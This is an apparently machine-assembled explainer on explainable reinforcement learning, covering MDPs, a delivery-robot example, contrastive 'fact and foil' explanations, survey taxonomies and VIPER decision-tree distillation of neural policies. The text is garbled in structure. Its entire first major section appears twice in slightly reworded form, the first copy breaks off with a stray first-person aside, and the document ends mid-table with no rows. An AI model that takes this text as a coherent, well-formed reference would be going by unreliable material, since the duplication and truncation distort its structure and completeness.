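# Explainable reinforcement learning: the questions it asks about an agent's strategy, actions and expected outcomes, and the methods that answer them

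## What explainable reinforcement learning asks

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to help people understand agents that learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker called the agent learns without being given step-by-step instructions. It tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward over time. Such agents have beaten people at Go, chess and poker, and engineers use the same approach to control robots. Most current agents store what they have learned as numbers in a neural network, and people cannot tell from those numbers why an agent chose an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the difficulty of predicting and verifying what these agents will do often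 limits their use in the real world.

People ask different questions about an agent. A developer may want to know why it learned an unwanted behavior, while an operator may only need to know why it just turned left. Explainable reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in which questions they can answer.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description of the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means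 that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent often receives only part of the state as input, called its observation. For example, a robot's camera may show the near end of a corridor but not the people around the corner.

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A rollout is a run of the agent in its environment or a simulator, recorded step by step. The return is the sum of rewards from now on:

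$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Chance usually plays a part in what happens, so the agent has to work with averages. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value is the average return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right] = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

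The right-hand side splits the Q-value into the reward for the action and the discounted value of the state that follows. An agent that has the best achievable Q-values can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know $T$ or $R$ in advance and has to estimate Q-values, or adjust its policy directly, from experience. One well-known algorithm, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after each step:

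$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network in place of a table of Q-values or a written-out policy.

### A delivery robot with two routes

A small example makes the different kinds of explanation easier to compare. A robot delivering parcels in a building can take a corridor, which takes 4 steps, or a hall, which takes 8. It gets a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for a delivery. On the last step of the corridor it may hit someone, which gives a reward of −30 and ends the run without a delivery. The chance of a collision is 0.3 when the corridor is crowded, 0.05 when it is empty, and zero in the hall.

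Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a safe run through the corridor returns $20 - 4 = 16$ and a collision returns $-30 - 4 = -34$. If $p$ is the chance of a collision, then

$$Q(\text{corridor}) = 16(1-p) - 34p = 16 - 50p, \qquad Q(\text{hall}) = 20 - 8 = 12$$

| State of the corridor | Collision chance | Q-value of corridor | Q-value of hall | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.3 | 1 | 12 | Hall |
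| Empty | 0.05 | 13.5 | 12 | Corridor |

The robot therefore takes the hall only when the corridor is crowded. The two routes break even at a collision chance of 0.08.

The Q-value of 1 for the crowded corridor is an average over runs that each end at either 16 or −34. Someone told only the Q-value learns which route is better but learns nothing about the risk of a crash.

### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain

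Much of the explanation research in machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that label inputs such as photographs. The label on one photograph does not change which photograph comes next. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, contrasts supervised learning, which assumes independent observations and an immediate response, with reinforcement learning, in which an agent may wait many steps for its reward and has to weigh short-term against long-term consequences.

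The robot's first step has a reward of −1 whether it enters the hall or the corridor, so the immediate rewards cannot explain its choice. The routes differ because a collision may happen three steps later in the corridor but never happens in the hall. An explanation has to include this possible future collision, using either the agent's own estimates or a simulator.

The agent's actions also determine what it observes. Once a robot has learned to avoid crowded corridors, its rollouts no longer include them, so people who study those rollouts and methods that learn from them have no examples of what the robot would do there.

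Other causes of an action lie outside the moment of decision, in the objective and the history of training. If the designer picks a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 1, the hall's Q-value drops from 12 to about 3.9, because the delivery is eight steps away. The robot would then accept a collision chance of almost 20 per cent before giving up the corridor, even though the building is the same. Training history can matter too. Suppose a robot starts with all its estimates at zero, learns with $\alpha = 0.1$, and always takes the route with the higher estimate. If its first trip through the empty corridor happens to end in a collision, its estimate for that route falls to −3.4. It goes to the hall next time, finds that deliveries there earn a reward, and never tries the empty corridor again, though the corridor is the better route. A classifier can also pick up quirks from its training data,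 but this robot's own earlier choices determined which data it had.

Older ways of explaining software do not carry over well to reinforcement learning. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could justify its advice by printing the rules it had followed. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out for MDPs because the calculation is too complex to show to a user directly. People also have trouble describing sequences of actions. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the classroom example of tying shoelaces, which most people can demonstrate far more easily than describe. This is one reason some methods explain an agent by showing examples of its behaviour.

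### The questions and where they came from

The main questions people ask about an agent, with the robot as the example, are these:

- What is the overall strategy? The robot uses the corridor when it is empty and the hall when it is crowded.
- When does the agent do X? "When do you take the hall?" calls for a condition, and Hayes and Shah built a query system for questions of this form.
- Why did it take this action? At 9:15 the robot turned into the hall because its sensors showed a crowd in the corridor.
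- Why not another action? The hall had an expected return of 12 and the corridor only 1.
- What would have changed the action? With a collision chance below 8 per cent, the robot would have taken the corridor.
- Why did it learn this habit? A robot that avoids even the empty corridor may owe the habit to one early crash.
- When should people expect an outcome? A corridor run ends at the fourth step, in a delivery or a collision, and a hall run delivers at the eighth.

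Work on some of these questions predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues considered power-plant operators, who have to take in a lot of information and act on it quickly during an emergency. The group had built a training assistant that used an MDP to recommend actions. The MDP is "factored", meaning that a set of named variables describes its state, in this case drum pressure, two flow rates and the power generated.

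The group's method, described in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, looks for the variable that matters most in the current state. It varies each variable in turn, holds the others fixed, and records how much the value $V$ changes. If two variables tie, it counts how often changing each one would change the best action. For the delivery robot, the only variable is the crowd. Varying it moves the value from 13.5 to 12 and changes the best action once. In ten test cases at the power plant, the method picked the same variable as a human expert every time. The group also ran an experiment with ten users, in which those who received explanations during training did better afterwards. This is evidence that explanations help trainees, but an expert wrote these by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether automatic ones help.

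Khan and his co-authors wanted to answer the question "Why has this recommendation been made?" for an MDP that advised computer science students on which pair of courses to take next. The explanation told a student how often a choice was likely to lead to a rewarded situation, such as finishing the required courses by the last term, and whether any other choice did better. When the authors showed explanations to 37 students, the students kept asking a different question, "Why is action a better than action b?", especially when they had preferred a different action themselves. The authors then extended the system so it could show the same figures for the student's own choice.

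In the same year, Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested "why" and "why not" explanations on more than 200 people, using a context-aware system, which acts on sensor readings. Explaining why the system had acted improved people's understanding of it and their trust in it, while explaining why it had not acted otherwise helped their understanding less. This is slightly at odds with what Khan's students wanted, but people may ask for a comparison and still learn more about how a system generally works from a plain "why". The system did not plan ahead, so the result may not apply to agents whose choices have effects over many steps.

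A list of questions from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, shaped the later field. Gunning (2016) presented these six user questions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to researchers who might bid for funding. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The others asked when the system succeeds, when it fails, when a user can trust it, and how to correct an error. Gunning's slides treat the last of these as optional, with a "perhaps" beside it and the label "extra credit" in the evaluation plan. One of the DARPA programme's two challenge areas was a reinforcement learning task in which an operator reviews what a simulated drone did on its missions and decides which jobs to give it next. The operator has to predict what the drone will do, so an explanation of a past decision is useful only if it helps predict future ones. Milani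 and her co-authors trace the recent growth of interest in XRL to this programme.

### Fact and foil

Khan's students were asking a contrastive question, of the form "why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Questioners often leave the foil unsaid. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

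The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition as a test for good answers. To explain why P happened rather than Q, an answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a barn fire. Oxygen helped cause the fire, but it does not explain why this barn burned rather than the neighbouring buildings, which also had oxygen. A lit cigarette in the hay does explain it. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that the condition is useful in practice because the explainer does not have to know every cause of the fact, only those that set it apart from the foil.

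Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, defends the condition against two rivals. The first is that it is enough to explain P and add that P ruled out Q. This fails when P and Q could both have happened, and it cannot explain why a good answer becomes a bad one when the foil changes. The second is David Lewis's proposal to cite a cause of P that would not have caused Q, had Q happened. Lewis's example was that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton supposes that both had invited him. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice.

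The right answer for the robot also depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why it used the hall at 9:15 today. If the foil is yesterday's run, when it used the corridor, the answer is that the corridor was crowded today and empty yesterday, a difference one can look for in the records of the two runs. If the foil is waiting by the door until the crowd had gone, the answer is that the designers gave the robot two routes and no option to wait, not that the corridor was crowded.

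The most common foil for an agent is another action it could have taken at the same moment, as in "Why did the agent take the hall at 9:15 rather than the corridor?" This kind of question is harder to answer because there was no corridor run at 9:15 to compare with. Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases, and he lists the exception as an open problem. XRL methods construct the missing case, for instance by estimating or simulating the outcome of a corridor run, so the answer depends on how good the estimate or simulator is.

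Lipton also leaves open what to do when some differences favor one option and some favor the other, which is the normal situation for an agent. The corridor saves the robot 4 steps, worth 4, but its collision risk subtracts 15 on average ($0.3 \times 50$), so the hall is better by 11. "Because of the collision risk" is a fair answer, but it leaves out the steps saved, and someone who wants to know how close the decision was will need both.

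Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three planning tasks and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". They classed 151 of the 168 (89.9 per cent) as contrastive questions about particular decisions in the plan, though I would not rely too heavily on that figure.

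## What explainable reinforcement learning asks

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make agents that learn from reward understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Nobody gives it step-by-step instructions. Such agents have beaten people at Go, chess and poker, and engineers use the same approach to control robots. Most current agents store what they have learned as numbers in a neural network, and people can't work out an agent's reasons simply by reading those numbers. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), these agents are often held back from real-world use because it is hard to predict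 and verify what they will do.

People ask different questions about an agent. A developer may want to know why it learned an undesirable behavior, while an operator may only need to know why it just turned left. A method that answers one question may not help answer the other.

### States, actions and returns

The task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends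 only on the present state and action. Often the agent receives only part of the state as input, called its observation. For example, a robot's camera may show the near end of a corridor but not the people around the corner.

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. A rollout is a step-by-step record of the agent running in its environment or a simulator. The return is the sum of rewards from now on:

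$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Chance usually plays a part in what happens, so the agent has to work with averages. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value is the average return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right] = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

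The right-hand side splits the Q-value into the reward for the action and the discounted value of the state that follows. An agent that knows the best achievable Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know $T$ or $R$ in advance. It has to estimate Q-values, or adjust its policy directly, from experience. One well-known algorithm, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after each step:

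$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table of Q-values or a written-out policy.

### A delivery robot with two routes

A small example makes the different kinds of explanation easier to compare. A robot delivers parcels in a building and chooses between two routes, a corridor that takes 4 steps and a hall that takes 8. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for a delivery. In the corridor, the robot may hit someone on the last step, which adds a reward of −30 and ends the run without a delivery. The chance of a collision is 0.3 when the corridor is crowded, 0.05 when it is empty, and zero in the hall.

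Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a safe run through the corridor returns $20 - 4 = 16$ and a collision returns $-30 - 4 = -34$. If $p$ is the chance of a collision, then

$$Q(\text{corridor}) = 16(1-p) - 34p = 16 - 50p, \qquad Q(\text{hall}) = 20 - 8 = 12$$

| State of the corridor | Collision chance | Q-value of corridor | Q-value of hall | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.3 | 1 | 12 | Hall |
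| Empty | 0.05 | 13.5 | 12 | Corridor |

The robot therefore takes the hall only when the corridor is crowded. The two routes break even at a collision chance of 0.08.

The crowded corridor's Q-value of 1 is an average over runs that each end at either 16 or −34. Someone told only that the corridor "is worth 1" learns which route is better but nothing about the risk of a crash.

### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain

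Much of the research on explaining machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that label an input such as a photograph. The label on one photograph does not change which photograph comes next. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, contrasts supervised learning, which assumes independent observations and an immediate response, with reinforcement learning, where an agent may wait many steps for its reward and has to weigh short-term against long-term consequences.

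The robot's first step gives a reward of −1 whether it enters the hall or the corridor, so the immediate rewards cannot explain its choice. Only the corridor route risks a collision, which would happen three steps later. An explanation has to include this possible collision, using either the agent's own estimates or a simulator.

The agent's actions also determine what it observes. A robot that has learned to avoid crowded corridors produces no new recordings of them, so people who study its new rollouts can't see what it would do there. A method that learns from those rollouts lacks the same examples.

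Other causes, such as the objective, lie outside the moment of decision. If the designer sets the discount factor to 0.9 instead of 1 and the building stays the same, the hall's Q-value drops from 12 to about 3.9, because the delivery is eight steps away. The robot would then keep choosing the corridor until the chance of a collision reached almost 20 per cent.

Another is the history of training. Suppose a robot starts with all its estimates at zero, learns with $\alpha = 0.1$, and always takes the route with the higher estimate. If its first trip through the empty corridor happens to end in a collision, its estimate for that route falls to −3.4. It takes the hall next time, earns positive rewards there, and never tries the empty corridor again, even though the corridor is the better route. A classifier can also pick up quirks from its training data, but the robot's own earlier choices determined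 what data it learned from.

Older ways of explaining software do not carry over well to reinforcement learning. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could justify its advice by printing a trace of its reasoning. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out for MDPs because the calculation is too complex to explain directly. People also have trouble describing sequences of actions. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites the classroom example of tying shoelaces, which most people can demonstrate far more easily than describe. This is one reason some methods explain an agent by showing examples of its behaviour.

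### The questions and where they came from

The main questions people ask about an agent, with the robot as the example, are these:

- What is the overall strategy? The robot uses the corridor when it is empty and the hall when it is crowded.
- When does the agent do X? "When do you take the hall?" calls for a condition, and Hayes and Shah built a query system for questions of this form.
- Why did it take this action? At 9:15 the robot turned into the hall because its sensors showed a crowd in the corridor.
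- Why not another action? The hall had an expected return of 12 and the corridor only 1.
- What would have changed the action? With a collision chance below 8 per cent, the robot would have taken the corridor.
- Why did it learn this habit? A robot that avoids even the empty corridor may owe the habit to one early crash.
- When should people expect an outcome? A corridor run ends at the fourth step, in a delivery or a collision, and a hall run delivers at the eighth.

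Researchers began working on some of these questions before deep reinforcement learning became popular. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) considered power-plant operators, who must absorb a lot of information and act quickly in an emergency. The group had built a training assistant that used an MDP to recommend actions. A factored MDP describes the state with a set of named variables, in this case drum pressure, two flow rates and power generation.

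In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde's group looks for the variable that matters most in the current state. The method varies each variable in turn, holds the others fixed, and measures how much the value $V$ changes. If two variables tie, it counts how often changing each one would change the best action. The delivery robot has only one variable, the crowd, and varying it moves the value from 13.5 to 12 and changes the best action once. In all ten test cases at the power plant, the method picked the same variable as a human expert. The group also ran an experiment with ten users, in which those who received explanations during training did better afterwards. This suggests that explanations help trainees, but an expert wrote these by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether automatic ones help.

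Khan and colleagues wanted to answer the question "Why has this recommendation been made?" for an MDP that advised university students on which pair of courses to take next. The explanation showed how often a choice was likely to lead to a rewarded situation, such as finishing the required courses by the last term, and whether any other choice did better. When 37 students were shown explanations, they repeatedly asked "Why is action a better than action b?", especially if they had preferred a different action. The researchers extended the system so that it could show the same figures for the student's own choice.

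In the same year, Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared "why" and "why not" explanations of a context-aware system (one that acts on sensor readings) in a study of more than 200 people. Explanations of why the system had acted improved people's understanding of it and trust in it, while explanations of why it had not acted otherwise improved understanding less. People may therefore want a comparison, as the students did, but still learn more about how a system generally works from a plain "why". The system did not plan ahead, though, so the result may not apply to agents whose choices have effects over many steps.

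The best-known list of questions came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented six user questions to researchers who might bid for funding. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The others were about when the system succeeds, when it fails, when a user can trust it, and how to correct an error. One of the DARPA programme's two challenge areas was a reinforcement learning task in which an operator reviews what a simulated drone did on its missions and decides which jobs to give it next. The operator has to predict what the drone will do, so an explanation of a past decision helps only if it also applies to future ones. Gunning treated error correction as optional, marking it "perhaps" in the list and "extra credit" in the evaluation plan. Milani and colleagues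 trace the recent growth of interest in explaining reinforcement learning to this programme.

### Fact and foil

The students who wanted to compare two courses were asking a contrastive question, which has the form "why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind but often leaves unsaid. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

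The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition as a test for good explanations. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, illustrate this with a barn fire. A lit cigarette in the hay explains why the barn burned and the neighbouring buildings did not. Oxygen was also a cause of the fire, but it does not explain the difference because the neighbouring buildings had it too. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds a practical benefit, which is that the explainer does not have to know every cause of P, only those that set it apart from Q.

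In *Making a Difference*, Lipton defends this approach against two rivals. The first is to explain P and then add that P ruled out Q. This fails when P and Q could both have happened, and it cannot account for why a good answer can become a bad one when the foil changes. The second is David Lewis's proposal to cite a cause of P that would not have caused Q, had Q happened. Lewis's own example was that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

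The right answer about the robot also depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why it used the hall at 9:15 today. If the foil is yesterday's run, when it used the corridor, the answer is that the corridor was crowded today and empty yesterday. Both runs took place, so one can look for a difference in their records. If the foil is waiting by the door until the crowd had gone, the crowd doesn't explain why the robot didn't wait. It didn't wait because its designers gave it two routes and no option to wait.

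The most obvious question, why the agent took the hall rather than the corridor at 9:15, is harder to answer because there was no corridor run at that moment to compare with. Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases, and he leaves the exception as an open problem. XRL methods construct the missing case, for instance by estimating or simulating how the corridor run would have turned out, so the answer is only as good as the estimate or the simulator.

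Lipton also doesn't say what to do when some differences favor one option and some favor the other, as they usually do for an agent. The corridor saves the robot 4 steps, which adds 4 to its expected return, but the collision risk subtracts 15 on average ($0.3 \times 50$), so the hall is better by 11. "Because of the collision risk" is a fair answer, but it omits the steps saved, and someone who wants to know how close the decision was needs both.

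Krarup and colleagues showed plans from three planning tasks to 15 people and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". They classed 151 of the questions, or 89.9 per cent, as contrastive questions about particular decisions in the plan. In 75 of the 151, however, the foil was that the planner might have left the action out, which is close to a plain "why did you do that?" Only 35 named another action for the same state. The participants also knew the planner's model well, and people who are still working out what an agent does may ask different questions.

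### Global, local and post-hoc explanations

A local explanation, such as "the corridor was crowded at 9:15", accounts for one decision. A global explanation, such as "the agent takes the hall when the corridor is crowded and the corridor otherwise", accounts for the whole policy. The kind people want can change as they get used to a system. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers automated drilling with a planner, users first asked global questions to check the planner's model, then local ones once they trusted it.

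Explanations also differ in when they become available. If the robot's policy is a two-line rule, people can read the policy itself, which researchers call intrinsic interpretability. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for an agent that wasn't built to be readable. Because it is separate from the policy, it can be wrong about the agent. Milani and colleagues warn against plausible rationalisations that aren't based on how the agent decided, because these may raise people's trust for no good reason.

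### How the surveys divide the field

There is no agreed way to sort the methods. Milani and colleagues, who review 49 papers, use three groups. Feature importance covers the immediate context of a single action. "Learning process and MDP" covers training experience and parts of the task such as the reward. The policy level covers long-term behaviour. Vouros separates explaining the agent's overall policy or objectives from explaining its response in a particular state. He calls the latter the "outcome explanation problem", where "outcome" means what the agent does, not what comes of it. He also adds a category for inspecting the internals of the agent's models. Dazeley and colleagues build on a causal framework from psychology and sort methods by whether they deal with the effect of the agent's perception or with its choice of action and the result.

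*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies more than 250 papers by what they explain and how they explain it. A paper may explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The labels "global" and "local" describe what is explained, while "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" describe how. Separating the two questions is useful because explanations with the same label can differ greatly. Bekkemoen points out that a readable copy of a policy and a set of example clips are both global explanations, but only the readable copy can be used to answer a specific "why" question.

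Taxonomies can classify the same method differently. Milani and colleagues put decision-tree policies under feature importance, because a tree shows which features led to each action. Saulières puts them under policy, because the main product is a readable policy, from which the explanation of any single action follows. Both choices are reasonable, but the number of papers in each category depends on which one is used.

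Rachum and colleagues pooled the surveys of Vouros, Milani and Saulières, using an earlier version of the last, and sorted the papers by explanation target, the thing that a method sets out to explain:

| Explanation target | Example question about the robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does it choose routes in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why did it enter the hall at 9:15? | 105 |
| Learning | How did training lead it to avoid the crowd? | 17 |
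| Trajectory | Which steps decided how this run ended? | 11 |
| Objective | What is it trying to maximise? | 3 |

About nine in ten of the 328 entries concern policies or single actions. This pattern is more reliable than the exact figures because the surveys overlap. Saulières drew his papers from twelve earlier reviews, including those of Vouros, Milani and Dazeley, so some papers may be counted more than once. His search also stopped at 2024. Even so, double counting is unlikely to explain why only 17 papers are on learning.

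The table has no separate row for two of the questions people ask, which are when to expect an outcome and why an agent has a particular habit. Rachum and colleagues argue that the existing targets cannot simply be extended to cover habits. They imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to a tenth of all requests. Explaining a single action would not help, because the song is a fine choice on any one occasion, and an explanation of the whole policy would mostly concern the millions of other songs. They propose a behaviour measure, a function that gives a policy a number for how strongly it shows a specified pattern of action.

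## The overall strategy rewritten as a readable policy

The most direct way to explain an agent's overall strategy is to give people a policy short enough to read. The delivery robot's rule for choosing a route, for example, fits on one line. Researchers can train a readable policy from the start, or they can train a neural network as usual and then distil it, which means training a simpler policy, called a surrogate, to imitate it.

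### Training in readable form

The usual readable form is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by reward. A neural network improves through many small adjustments to its weights, but a small adjustment to a threshold in one of a tree's questions usually leaves every action the same and occasionally replaces one with another. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) describes one workaround, which is to train a tree whose questions have graded answers and then convert them to yes-or-no questions. The converted tree only approximates the trained one, so it isn't guaranteed to perform well.

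Vos and Verwer's own method searches for the best possible tree of a given size. It uses a variable $x_{s,a}$ for how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. A solver then maximises the total reward

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} T(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint makes the visits add up: the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. Further constraints let $x_{s,a}$ be above zero only if a tree of the chosen size picks $a$ in $s$. If the solver finishes, it has also proved that no tree of that size does better.

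In 8 of 13 test environments, trees with just 7 questions came close to the best return any policy could achieve. But the method requires $T$ and $R$, which a reinforcement learning agent normally doesn't know, and it has to list every state. Solving time can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so researchers mostly use distillation for larger tasks.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

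Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a distillation method that many later papers build on or compare themselves with. It starts from a trained network and its Q-values and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network itself, and after that it is the latest tree.
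2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

Running the tree as well as the network produces examples of the tree's mistakes. A good network's rollouts never include a crowded corridor, but an early tree may enter one by mistake, and the network can then supply the right actions for getting out.

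The weight is the difference between the best and the worst action in a state. For the robot, the crowded state has a weight of $12 - 1 = 11$ and the empty one a weight of $13.5 - 12 = 1.5$, so a mistake in a crowd counts about seven times as much. (Some methods for choosing which moments to show in video summaries use a similar quantity.)

Suppose the corridor is crowded on one trip in five and the tree is so small that it has to choose the same route every time. Always taking the corridor matches the network on 80 per cent of trips but loses an average of $0.2 \times 11 = 2.2$ of return per trip. Always taking the hall matches the network on only 20 per cent of trips but loses an average of $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. Without weights, the fitted tree takes the corridor because most of the examples have that label. With weights, crowded states make up about 65 per cent of the training set, so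 the tree takes the hall. A tree with room for one question would get both states right with or without weights, so the weights matter mainly when a tree is too small to copy the network fully.

If the surrogate takes action $\hat\pi(s)$ in state $s$, it loses $V(s) - Q(s, \hat\pi(s))$ compared with the network. Bastani and colleagues prove that this loss, averaged over the states the surrogate visits and multiplied by the number of steps, equals the difference between the network's return and the surrogate's. They also construct a task where a policy that agrees with the best policy in all but one state earns no reward, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum.

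The theory does not fully cover VIPER, though, because the performance guarantee applies to surrogates with a convex training loss, and trees don't have one. The weight is also based on the worst possible mistake, so with three or more actions it can overstate how much reward the tree's actual mistake would lose. For networks that have action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ instead. This measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may be a poor guide to how much reward a mistake would lose.

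### What the 2018 trees could do

The main test was Pong, an Atari table-tennis game with scores from −21 to 21. The network played from screen images, but the tree received numbers for the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of its own paddle. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, the older algorithm that VIPER extends by adding weights. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both questions and final actions as nodes.

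| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are much smaller, but the last point still made the tree six times as large. Its advantage over DAgger has not appeared in every test either. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that on Atari Pong, trees of the same size did about equally well on average with and without the weights. They suggest that the cause might be poor Q-value estimates, or differences in the kind of tree and in how they limited its size.

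VIPER was designed mainly for verification, which means proving that a policy has some property instead of just testing for it. For five Pong states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action, which took under 3 seconds per state. On a neural network trained for the comparison, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

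The researchers could not prove that the tree always wins at Atari Pong because they had no equations for how the game behaves, so they wrote a toy version with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests, but verification revealed that it could lose. When the ball starts close to an edge, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one question to the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed this. With either fix, they proved that the tree never loses, provided that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays above a minimum.

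In cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a tree with one question and two possible actions earned the maximum return. The safety proof for this task covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the pole would settle upright in the long run, but found that neither the tree nor the network had this property. So they distilled another tree from a conventional controller and proved that it had the property for small disturbances only.

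### Programs, rules and concept bottlenecks

A tree is only one way of writing a policy down. The table shows how the robot's policy might look in four forms.

| Form | The robot's policy | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
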